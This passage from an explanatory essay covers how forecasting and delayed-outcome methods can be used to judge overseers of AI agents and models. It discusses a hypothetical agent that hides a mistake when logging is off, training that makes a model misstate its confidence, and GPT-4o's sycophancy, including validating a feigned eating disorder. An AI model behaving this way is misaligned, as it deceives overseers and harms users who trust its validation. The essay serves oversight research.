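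| Will an outside security firm find a serious flaw in the agent's code? | The firm's signed report, due February 15 | Yes if the firm rates any flaw "high" or "critical" |

The accountant waits until the end of February because some overcharges surface late. Small differences in wording matter too. The question-writing instructions in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) distinguish "by January", which covers the whole period from now until then, from "in January", which covers only that month.

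The shop also has to decide what happens to the questions if it withdraws the agent's new permission on November 20. It would do better to settle them using the days the agent ran with that permission than to cancel them. The shop would be most likely to withdraw the permission if the agent looked dangerous, so canceling would remove the questions most likely to resolve "yes".

The engineer answers 4%, 10% and 15%. Her colleague gives the same answers except on logins, where he says 40%. They now know that they disagree about logins, and the logs will provide some evidence about whose estimate was better.

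None of the three questions covers what the agent would do in a situation that never came up. Suppose the agent would hide a mistake if it noticed that the logs were off. If the logs stay on for all three months, the three questions could resolve "no" both for this agent and for one that would have reported the mistake. More questions about the same three months wouldn't distinguish the two agents, though a staged test might. The questions also don't determine how much harm is acceptable. The shop chose the $5,000 threshold, so a loss of $4,900 would count as a "no" even if the customers who lost the money thought it was too much.

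### Practice on events that have already happened

A language model can get much more practice on such questions than an engineer can. Its knowledge ends roughly where its training data ends, so it can forecast later events whose outcomes people already know. Developers can collect thousands of these events and train the model on them without waiting for the outcomes.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model on forecasts that later news resolves. For each question, the researchers pick a date and withhold every news article published after it. The model reads the earlier articles, reasons in writing and states a probability, repeating this four times. A second model, the *resolver*, reads the later news and decides whether the event happened. The resolver never sees the forecasts, so the forecaster cannot raise its score by persuading the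 resolver, though the resolver's mistakes still add noise to the scores. The researchers then score the forecasts with the logarithmic rule and adjust the model so that the reasoning behind the better forecasts becomes more likely.

The adjustment compares the forecasts with one another, using an algorithm called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO):

advantage of a forecast = its reward − the average reward of its group

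Suppose the four forecasts are 10%, 30%, 50% and 80%, and the reward is minus the Brier score. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.81, −0.49, −0.25 and −0.04. The 80% forecast has an advantage of +0.36 and the 10% forecast has −0.41, so training favors the reasoning that led to 80%, even if the event was a fluke. But if such events happen only one time in ten, the 80% forecast has an advantage of −0.39 in each of the other nine cases. Its average advantage is about −0.32, compared with +0.17 for the 10% forecast.

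The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can remove the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule provides. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and the group contains two forecasts, 0% and 10%. Nine times in ten the event doesn't happen, and the 0% forecast gets an advantage of +0.005. The tenth time it gets −0.095, so the honest 10% forecast does better on average. Dividing by the standard deviation turns all these advantages into +1 or −1. The 0% forecast then gets +1 nine times in ten and −1 the tenth time, so training pushes the model toward false certainty.

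Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, found this kind of overconfidence in practice. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without it. In one case the model described a probability as "almost zero" in its reasoning but answered exactly zero. Without the division, some answers became gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so the researchers added penalties for both.

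Questions with open-ended answers need a different reward. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, ask questions such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine by July 17, 2025. The model names someone and gives a probability q that the name is right. It scores 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong. If the name has a chance c of being right, the expected score is

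c[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − c)q² = 2cq − q²,

which is highest at q = c, where it equals c². The rule therefore rewards honesty but pays very little for a long shot. A name with a 10% chance earns 0.01 on average, and answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0. A model that Chandak and colleagues trained with this reward gave the "Unknown" answer about 40% of the time. They then added one point for every correct name, which raises the expected reward for the same long shot to 0.11. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so the model still has no reason to misstate its confidence. The "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

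### What the training achieved

The 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues used 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and 100,000 questions generated by a language model. Polymarket is a market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. *Future-as-Label* uses only generated questions for training but also tests the model on questions people wrote for Metaculus, a forecasting site. In March 2026 the forecasting company Mantic reported a third experiment in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post for Thinking Machines. Mantic's software researched each question and summarized the background, and the model used the summary to predict when the event would happen.

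| Study | Model | Training questions | Test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 110,000 | 1,265 from Polymarket | Brier score 0.215 | 0.190 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 293 from Metaculus | Brier score 0.247 | 0.179 |
| Thinking Machines, 2026 | gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 | A Metaculus tournament from 2025 | 38.6 points | 45.8 points |

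Lower Brier scores are better. On Mantic's scale, perfect foresight scores 100 and always forecasting 50% scores 0. The rows can't show which method is best because the questions differ in difficulty.

Always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and Qwen3-32B did barely better than that on the Metaculus questions before training. After training, it beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211. The Polymarket result is more modest. Combining seven forecasts for each question, the trained model scored 0.190, slightly better than the 0.202 of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, but worse than the market price's 0.151. Mantic's model finished marginally above the best general models it was compared with. Training improved its score by about 7 points when it had the research summaries and forecasting tools, but by only 3 without them.

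Chandak and colleagues put most of their effort into preparing the questions. One model wrote 745,000 candidate questions from about 248,000 news articles. Another model rejected most of them, often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. More than 40% of the questions it selected gave away the answer in their wording, and training on these leaks made the model worse at forecasting. After filtering and rewriting, 52,183 questions remained. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these and 2,000 Metaculus questions achieved a better Brier score than the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss on 302 new questions.

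Such a collection soon becomes outdated because newer models already know the answers. For a comparison, *AlphaBet* (2026) had to regenerate the same number of questions from news published between August 2025 and February 2026.

Some of these researchers have a commercial interest in good results. Mantic sells forecasts. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, its customers include people who make trading decisions, and it has worked for the British government. *Future-as-Label* has four authors, all of whom work at Lightning Rod Labs, and the 2025 study has five, three of whom work there. The company owns the software that generated questions for both papers. Chandak and colleagues work at research institutes in Germany and have released their data and models.

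### How a test can flatter a forecaster

All three studies in the table test models on events that are already over, which researchers call *backtesting*. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains several ways a backtest can make a model look better than it is.

The way researchers choose questions can reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a researcher used the question in a 2025 backtest because its answer was already known. A model given the test date could infer that the answer was "no", since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of problem in at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset and at least 10% in another. For their 2025 test set, Turtel and colleagues removed this clue by keeping only questions whose scheduled closing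 date had passed.

Search engines can also leak information about later events. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 ranked pages about American politics highly, though the date had no special political meaning until the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Filtering out misdated pages wouldn't fix this, because the ranking itself reflects later events. Chandak and colleagues instead used a fixed news archive and withheld everything from the month before each question resolved.

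A model's training data may be more recent than its developers think. GPT-4o normally responded that it had no information about events after October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month, though they concede it might have guessed from earlier reports. They regard a model's release date as the only safe cutoff. By that standard, *Future-as-Label* is open to some doubt, because its test forecasts start on February 1, 2025, and Qwen3 was not released until April. Chandak and colleagues note that Qwen3 has no official cutoff date.

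Training data can also leak information about later events. A model trained on the result of an election can easily guess who won the primaries. Mantic's training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, while its test questions come from the second quarter of 2025. The model was not trained on the test questions, but it may have learned about the consequences of the events they covered from later training questions. Mantic's post mentions no step to prevent this. In their 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues trained on each question once, in date order, and tested only on later ones.

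Even without leaks, the questions may be unrepresentative. News reports mostly cover things that happened, so questions written from them are rarely about things that didn't. Paleka and colleagues cite a generated question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Simple classifiers could answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that dataset using such shortcuts. The shop would have the same problem if it wrote its questions in February from its own incident reports. Every question would be about something that went wrong, so an overseer who always predicted harm would score very well.

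A large number of questions can also provide very little evidence if the events are correlated. For example, 100 questions might all resolve "yes" if one party wins an election and "no" if the other does, which makes them equivalent to a single question. If the parties have equal chances, a forecaster who correctly answers 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25. If two other forecasters each assign a 100% chance to a different party winning, one of them will get a perfect score and rank first, even though each had a worse expected score of 0.5. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods to reduce this problem.

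Finally, the recorded answers may be wrong. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% for one automated method of resolving questions. Those rates may be tolerable for questions about elections but not for rare harms. If 20 of 1,000 approvals cause harm and the resolver gets 2% of all cases wrong, about half of the harms it records will be false alarms.

Paleka and colleagues argue that such errors are hard to rule out in a backtest, but they do not claim to have proved that any published result is inflated.

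### Bots against people in 2026

Live tournaments avoid many of these problems because nobody knows the answers when the forecasters submit them. Metaculus has run tournaments between bots and its Pros, a group of selected, skilled human forecasters. The team of top bots finished 20.03 points per question behind the Pros in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points behind in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the difference then fell to 0.26 points, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the individual ranking, though, four of the ten Pros beat every bot.

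In September a bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other bots came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. These wins are not conclusive. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, which competes in these tournaments, describes recent results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests.

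Much of the argument concerns ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute acknowledged that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the statistical adjustment it uses to compare them with those of newer systems becomes less reliable over time.

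Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions, though teamwork and updating are central to how they normally work. It also suspected that AI systems were partly copying market prices, since GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market price they received. This included the superforecasters, so the result doesn't show that people are better. A good score on those questions may require little more than repeating the price. The best AI systems therefore seem to be about as accurate as very good human forecasters on short-range public questions, though it is unclear how much of that accuracy comes from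 the market price. They would have no such price to repeat when forecasting whether the shop's agent will log in to the wrong system.

### Grading forecasts about AI

Forecasters have also made predictions about AI itself, and enough of these have resolved to be graded. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered long-term dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines 38 shorter-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

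Superforecasters and experts both did badly on at least one important AI question. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025, so their Brier penalties are 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score.

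Forecasters seem to have kept making the same mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay from November 2026, says that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. Its examples include a summer 2026 forecast of a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year.

Some experts interviewed for the essay doubted that this reveals a special weakness. Events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and advances in AI are so closely related that several years of surprises may amount to one mistake. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from how often similar things have happened before, works poorly in a field that changes this quickly. Telling an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress doesn't seem to help. According to the institute's experts, the forecaster then raises its estimates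 on every AI question without working out what rapid progress would imply.

These grades are limited evidence about long-run danger. A short-range question can help people choose between two long-range views only if the views imply different answers to it. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 1% and another at 20%, but both give a 60% chance that a model will pass some test by next June. The test result would not be evidence for either view over the other. The Olympiad question is more useful, because the experts gave the actual result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. That is a reason to take the experts' view of the speed of AI progress more seriously, but someone who is right about the speed could still be wrong about whether people will be able to control AI.

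Skill also fades as the horizon gets longer. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away about as accurately as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. This is good evidence that skill lasts for most of a year, but also that both groups find distant events harder to predict. Astral Codex Ten cites one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, and it involved only people. Most of the long-run questions in the 2022 tournament will resolve too late to help anyone decide which forecasters to trust.

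### From public events to a model's behavior

An organization might train a model to forecast thousands of public events and then use it as an overseer. Some of the forecasting skill carries over to other tasks. After Chandak and colleagues trained a model to forecast, its stated confidence also matched its accuracy more closely on SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, three sets of factual and academic questions that don't involve forecasting. An overseer with reliable confidence estimates could pass the cases it is likely to get wrong to a person. But this experiment measured how well the model judged its own answers to exam questions, not how well it could predict what another model will do with access to a payment system.

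Skill doesn't always transfer even between types of forecasting question. It did in *Future-as-Label*, where a model trained on generated questions also improved on human-written ones. But Chandak and colleagues found that training only on open-ended questions did not improve performance on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so they included both types in the final training. Forecasters who did well on elections and wars also did worse on AI progress, the subject closest to oversight. Kahneman and Klein's fractionated expertise may apply to models as well as to auditors.

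Oversight judgments also tend to be conditional. The engineer is predicting whether the agent will overcharge customers if the shop gives it more freedom. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The institute is now testing AI systems with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and compare the results. The shop can't go back to November and choose differently, but a developer can come fairly close by running an agent many times from the same starting point in a test environment.

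Forecasters also have far more information about public events than about a new agent. Chandak and colleagues found that adding relevant news articles raised accuracy by 9 to 18% across a range of models. Journalists don't report on a new agent's behavior before its release, so an overseer would have to rely on test results, logs and the behavior of earlier versions. A forecaster whose main strength is finding and weighing news might have little advantage in predicting what the agent will do.

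OpenAI's deployment simulations would allow a more direct test. Before a release, the company could give forecasters the previous model's rates of misbehavior and a description of what had changed, then ask them to predict the new rate in each of the 20 categories. It could score their predictions against the measured rates and compare them with a forecast of no change, which its own simulation failed to beat on average for GPT-5.4. If the forecasters with the best records on public events also predicted these rates best, an organization would have some reason to choose its overseers by those records.

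## Outcomes that arrive too late

The shop's three questions about its agent all resolve within four months, but many questions about AI systems take longer to resolve than the systems stay in use. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026, or about one model every ten weeks. Suppose an evaluator judged at the launch of GPT-5 that following its advice for a year would leave users no worse off. No one could score that judgment until August 2026, and by then OpenAI had also introduced GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The evaluator would have judged five more models before learning whether she was right about the first.

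A model can also change while keeping the same name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), in about a year the company made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model.

### Slow lessons and outdated lessons

Delay slows the overseer's learning. If the shop's engineer reviews 400 changes a year and each outcome takes 60 days to arrive, she reviews about 66 more changes before she learns how a given change turned out. If outcomes take a year, she reviews 400 more, and she may make the same mistake in all of them.

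Delay can also make the lesson outdated. By the time an evaluator of GPT-5 learns whether a judgment about it was right, most people will have stopped using the model. By contrast, a surgeon may wait ten years to learn how long a type of artificial hip lasts, but the lesson is still useful because her future patients will have much the same bodies as her past ones.

An organization can partly make up for slow learning by following many judgments at once, but the old cases may still not resemble the new ones. Lessons about the overseer probably stay useful longest. If an evaluator's judgments at 95% confidence came true only 70% of the time across five models, her next 95% judgment should be treated as about 70%. A finding that GPT-5 gave poor advice about loans, by contrast, may not apply to GPT-5.6 at all.

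Hindsight simulation avoids the wait by using simulated consequences. Researchers in medicine and economics instead look for something real that they can measure early.

### Early measurements that stand in for late ones

A *surrogate outcome* is an early measurement that researchers use in place of a later outcome it is thought to predict. Cancer researchers measure tumor size because waiting to compare death rates could take years. Technology companies also want to know long-term effects, but most of their experiments last two weeks or less.

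Suppose a company with a financial advice chatbot tests a new style of answering on a random half of its users. The company wants to know whether the new style changes how many users lose money within a year by following the advice. After one month, it knows only which users have complained.

Complaints could predict losses very well and still be a bad surrogate. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition:

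W ⊥ Y | S, X

Here W is the treatment (the old or new style), Y is the late outcome (whether the user loses money), S is the surrogate (whether the user complains), and X is what the company knew about the user beforehand. The condition means that once we know S and X, also knowing W does not help predict Y. Among similar users who complained, those who had the new style must be as likely to lose money as those who had the old one, and the same must hold among those who did not complain. The condition fails if the new style also encourages people to take out larger loans without making them complain.

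Such failures are common enough that researchers often argue about whether the condition holds. Smaller classes, for example, may raise children's later earnings partly by improving skills that test scores do not measure. A study that used test scores as its only surrogate would miss that part of the effect.

### Learning the link from old data

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome. The method requires an older dataset that contains the early measurements and the late outcome, though it need not record the treatment. It also requires data from the new experiment, which include the treatment and the early measurements but not the late outcome, because that has not happened yet.

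The old data provide the *surrogate index*, which is the average late outcome among old cases with the same early measurements and background:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, old data]

The researchers then calculate the index for everyone in the new experiment. With random assignment, the estimated long-term effect is

τ = E[μ(S, X) | treated] − E[μ(S, X) | untreated].

Suppose that with the company's earlier chatbots, 30% of users who complained in the first month lost money within the year, compared with 5% of those who didn't. In the new experiment, 20% of users with the old style complain in the first month, as do 10% of those with the new one. The index predicts that 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 10% of users with the old style will lose money, compared with 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 7.5% with the new one. The company can estimate after one month that the new style will keep 25 more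 users per 1,000 from losing money.

This estimate depends on three assumptions. Among users with the same background, the treatment must be unrelated to how they would have fared anyway, which random assignment ensures. Prentice's condition must hold in the new experiment. The old and new cases must also be *comparable*, meaning that people with the same early measurements and background have the same chance of each late outcome in both datasets. The company cannot test Prentice's condition or comparability when it makes the estimate, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

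Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job-training program that had run randomized experiments in four places and followed people for nine years. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and the treatment records for Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, then tried to estimate the program's long-term effect in Riverside. An index built from the first six quarters of data came close to the measured effect on employment over nine years. Its standard errors were 35% smaller than those from the actual nine-year outcomes, which would need more than twice as many participants to match that precision. The index can give a more precise estimate because it leaves out much of the luck that affects people's jobs over nine years.

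*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a business experiment with a similar result. Researchers waited 18 months to check an index against the revenue customers brought in. From the second month on, they could not distinguish the index's estimates from the effect on 18-month revenue. But choosing which customers to target based directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. Early data can therefore help predict a late outcome even when it is a poor target itself.

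### When complaints change their meaning

The Riverside study tested the method under favorable conditions, because the old and new cases came from the same program in the same state. A new AI model may differ from its predecessors in ways that change what the early measurements mean.

Suppose the financial chatbot now runs on a more persuasive model. Under the earlier models, a complaint usually meant that the advice had gone wrong. Under the new one, most users don't notice bad advice, and most of those who complain spotted the mistake in time. Only 10% of those who complain lose money, compared with 20% of other users. If a change in style again halves complaints from 20% to 10%, the share of users who lose money rises from 18% to 19%. The old index would still predict a fall from 10% to 7.5%, which is wrong in both level and direction.

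Prentice's condition can still hold in this example, because the new style may affect losses only through complaints. But the company estimated the link between complaints and losses from models that no longer exist, and more data from those models would only make the wrong estimate look more precise.

Comparability can also fail because people start using a model differently. In 2025 OpenAI observed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. If the company had learned how early ratings relate to later wellbeing from questions about spreadsheets, it could infer little from that about advice on leaving a marriage.

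The link in the old data may have been misleading even for the old models, since people who complain may be more careful with money. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) proposes building the index from many past experiments instead. AI companies run many such experiments, and could check whether the changes that reduced complaints also reduced losses a year later. This would correct for complainers being more careful with money, but the experiments would still concern old models.

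Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. A developer could do this across releases, for example by learning an index from GPT-5 users and checking it against long-term outcomes for users of each later model. If the index predicted those outcomes for five releases, the developer would have some reason to trust it for the sixth. But each check has to wait for the long-term outcomes, and the index may still fail for the sixth model.

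### An update that users liked

OpenAI relied on early signals when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The model's results on prepared test questions had generally looked good. OpenAI had also run A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their reactions with other users'. Those who tried the update seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly identified the problem as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later described this as "the wrong call".

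The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about someone who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations, which it answered by celebrating hunger.

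The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they seemed, because user approval had also helped to train the model. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Training and the A/B tests both favored replies that people liked immediately, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well in both.

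Companies often estimate a change's long-term effect on a measure from its short-term effect on the same measure, sometimes multiplying by a conversion factor. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which examines how companies handle outcomes that arrive late, calls such an estimate an "autosurrogate". For example, a company might assume that people who like a chatbot this week will still be glad of it next year. That assumption fails when the chatbot flatters people, because flattery raises approval now without improving the advice.

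OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to publish known limitations with each update. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

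That last change brings back the original problem, because OpenAI may have replaced the model several times before it can measure long-term satisfaction. A surrogate index could provide an earlier estimate, but only if the new model's users resemble the old model's users in relevant ways.

Hindsight may also make the testers' warning look better than it was. OpenAI does not report how often testers had similar concerns about updates that turned out well. If every update felt off to them, their warning contained almost no information. OpenAI could check this by asking testers before each release how likely it is that the company will have to withdraw the update within 30 days, then comparing their estimates with what happens.

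OpenAI's accounts also don't establish what happened to people who acted on the model's advice. The company withdrew the update because of what the model was saying and how users reacted in the first few days. These were also early signals, though better ones than the thumbs-up ratings.

### Forecasters who predict each other

Some researchers have tried to score judgments without waiting for outcomes. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, recruit forecasters with good records and divide them into two teams that cannot communicate with each other. Each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. An organizer can pay them as soon as both teams have finished, even if the question is about the next century.

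The method relies on what forecasters expect of one another. If I believe the other team is skilled and trying to be accurate, my best guess at its median is my own best estimate of the truth. But forecasters can also win by agreeing on a less careful estimate. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next hundred years. They would earn the full prize for agreement if they all said zero without doing any work, all said 100 million after a quick search, or all said 500 million after careful modeling. If everyone knows that one member always does the careful work, the others can match her only by doing it too.

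Forecasters may also leave out information that they think the other team lacks. The proposed remedy is large teams. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure report, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.90⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

In an experiment with 1,284 people, Karger and colleagues used ten questions that would resolve within a month, about topics such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They told one group that the most accurate forecasters would win a prize, a second that the prize would go to those whose forecasts were closest to a superforecaster panel's, and a third that a random draw would decide. The groups rewarded for accuracy and for matching the panel had almost the same median error (p = 0.40), and both did better than the random-draw group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast, the group rewarded for matching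 the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy (p = 0.03).

This was an easier test than the method would face in practice. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that participants were predicting the forecasts of a panel of better forecasters, not those of another group like their own. The panel's members were also competing to be accurate about the real outcomes. The experiment did not include two equal teams whose pay depended only on each other.

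### Agreeing on the wrong answer

The main weakness of reciprocal scoring follows from simple algebra. Suppose the true value is θ, and both teams share an error b, perhaps because they read the same misleading report. A forecaster says f = θ + b + e₁ and the other team's median is m = θ + b + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are their separate errors. The penalty is

(f − m)² = (e₁ − e₂)².

Both θ and b cancel out, so the forecaster is not penalized for the shared error b, however large it is. If the separate errors are independent and average zero, a forecaster who avoids the shared error receives an average penalty that is b² higher.

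A second study by Karger and colleagues illustrates how large such an error can be. In August 2020 they asked two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, with and without 13 policies such as a mask mandate. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for total deaths without a new policy was 280,000. The reported total was just under 379,000, close to their 75th percentile. If both teams' medians were near 280,000, a forecaster who had correctly predicted 379,000 would have received one of the worst scores on that question. The ranking of the policies may be more accurate than the total, but nobody can check it directly because most of the policies never took effect as described.

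Evaluators of AI systems are especially likely to share errors, since many read the same safety reports and run the same tests. Suppose two panels both put the chance that a model will cause a serious accident within ten years at 2%. An evaluator who has found a flaw that the others missed, and who believes the chance is 30%, would score better by reporting 2%. Choosing panelists by their forecasting records may not solve this, because even top forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Panels of copies of one model would probably agree even more closely, for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

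### A market that settles itself

Reciprocal scoring keeps forecasters apart, but *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which they take turns. Each person sees all the earlier forecasts, adds what they know and states a new probability. The market has a small, fixed chance of closing after each forecast. The last forecast serves as the answer, because the person who made it had the most information.

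A forecaster's pay depends on how much they moved the market toward that final forecast. If the previous probability was p, the forecaster says q and the final forecast is r, they receive

r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

Suppose the market gives a model a 10% chance of causing a certain harm, and an evaluator raises this to 20%. If the final forecast is 30%, she earns about 0.13. If it is 5%, she loses about 0.08.

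A forecaster near the end could mislead the person whose forecast will determine her pay. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which an honest forecaster would say 49%. If she says 99% instead, the next person, who knows very little, believes her and says about the same. Under a simpler version of the rule, her score improves from −0.693 to −0.055, because confident agreement scores higher than uncertain agreement. The market therefore pays the last few people a flat fee. Everyone else is far enough from the end for later evidence to outweigh a false report.

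Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if everyone else is honest, each forecaster does best by being honest too. They assume that the forecasters start from the same prior beliefs and that their evidence is independent given the truth. Evaluators who rely on the same flawed test don't satisfy the second assumption. Suppose they start from even odds that a model is safe, and passing the test should raise the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. If five evaluators each treat the same result as new evidence, the odds grow to 3⁵, or 243 to 1, and the market reaches 99.6%. The final forecaster has seen the most forecasts, but they all rest on one test, and the market pays the other forecasters for having moved toward the same mistake.

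Forecasters in the market can also settle on repeating the same uninformative number. In that case, nobody after the first forecaster earns anything from the scoring rule, so honesty should be more attractive. But this is a theoretical result, and Srinivasan and colleagues say the market still needs empirical tests.

Experiments with related methods give some reason for caution. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of rewarding honest answers that nobody can verify and found the evidence for them "sparse and weak". In one experiment he describes, people who were paid for matching one another's reports in a simple game quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more. People who received a fixed payment were more truthful. Cheating was unusually easy in this game because participants played many rounds and could see what each combination of answers would earn.

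Developers could test a self-resolving market on questions that do resolve, such as how often a new model misbehaves, before relying on it for questions that won't.

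## Harms too rare to learn from

Late outcomes eventually arrive, but some harms are so rare that an overseer can check every case for years without seeing one to learn from.

Suppose the shop's agent makes 1,000 payment changes without overcharging anyone. If each change independently has a probability p of causing an overcharge, the chance of this record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.003, so the record is compatible with any rate from zero to 3 in 1,000. The *rule of three* generalizes this. If n cases produce no harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n, where 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded. The shop would need 30,000 changes without an overcharge to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000.

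Drug companies face the same problem when a trial shows no sign of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule in medical writing to 1975, and notes that using the bound to label a side effect's frequency can make it look more common than it is. The bound also depends on how carefully people looked for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. If the shop notices only half of all overcharges, its bound after 1,000 changes with no overcharge noticed is 6 in 1,000.

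Language models handle far more cases than the shop does, but their worst failures can be much rarer. Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a deployment simulation of one million is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. Yet a service with a billion conversations a day would produce about 100 such failures daily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent in deployment.

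### How many harms it takes to recognize skill

Seeing one failure is much easier than finding out who is good at predicting failures. In the earlier example of 1,000 approvals, one overseer always stated the base rate of 2%, while another flagged 5% of the actions and caught half the harms. Her Brier score was better by only 0.0017. The number of resolved cases needed to detect such a difference is roughly

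n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)²,

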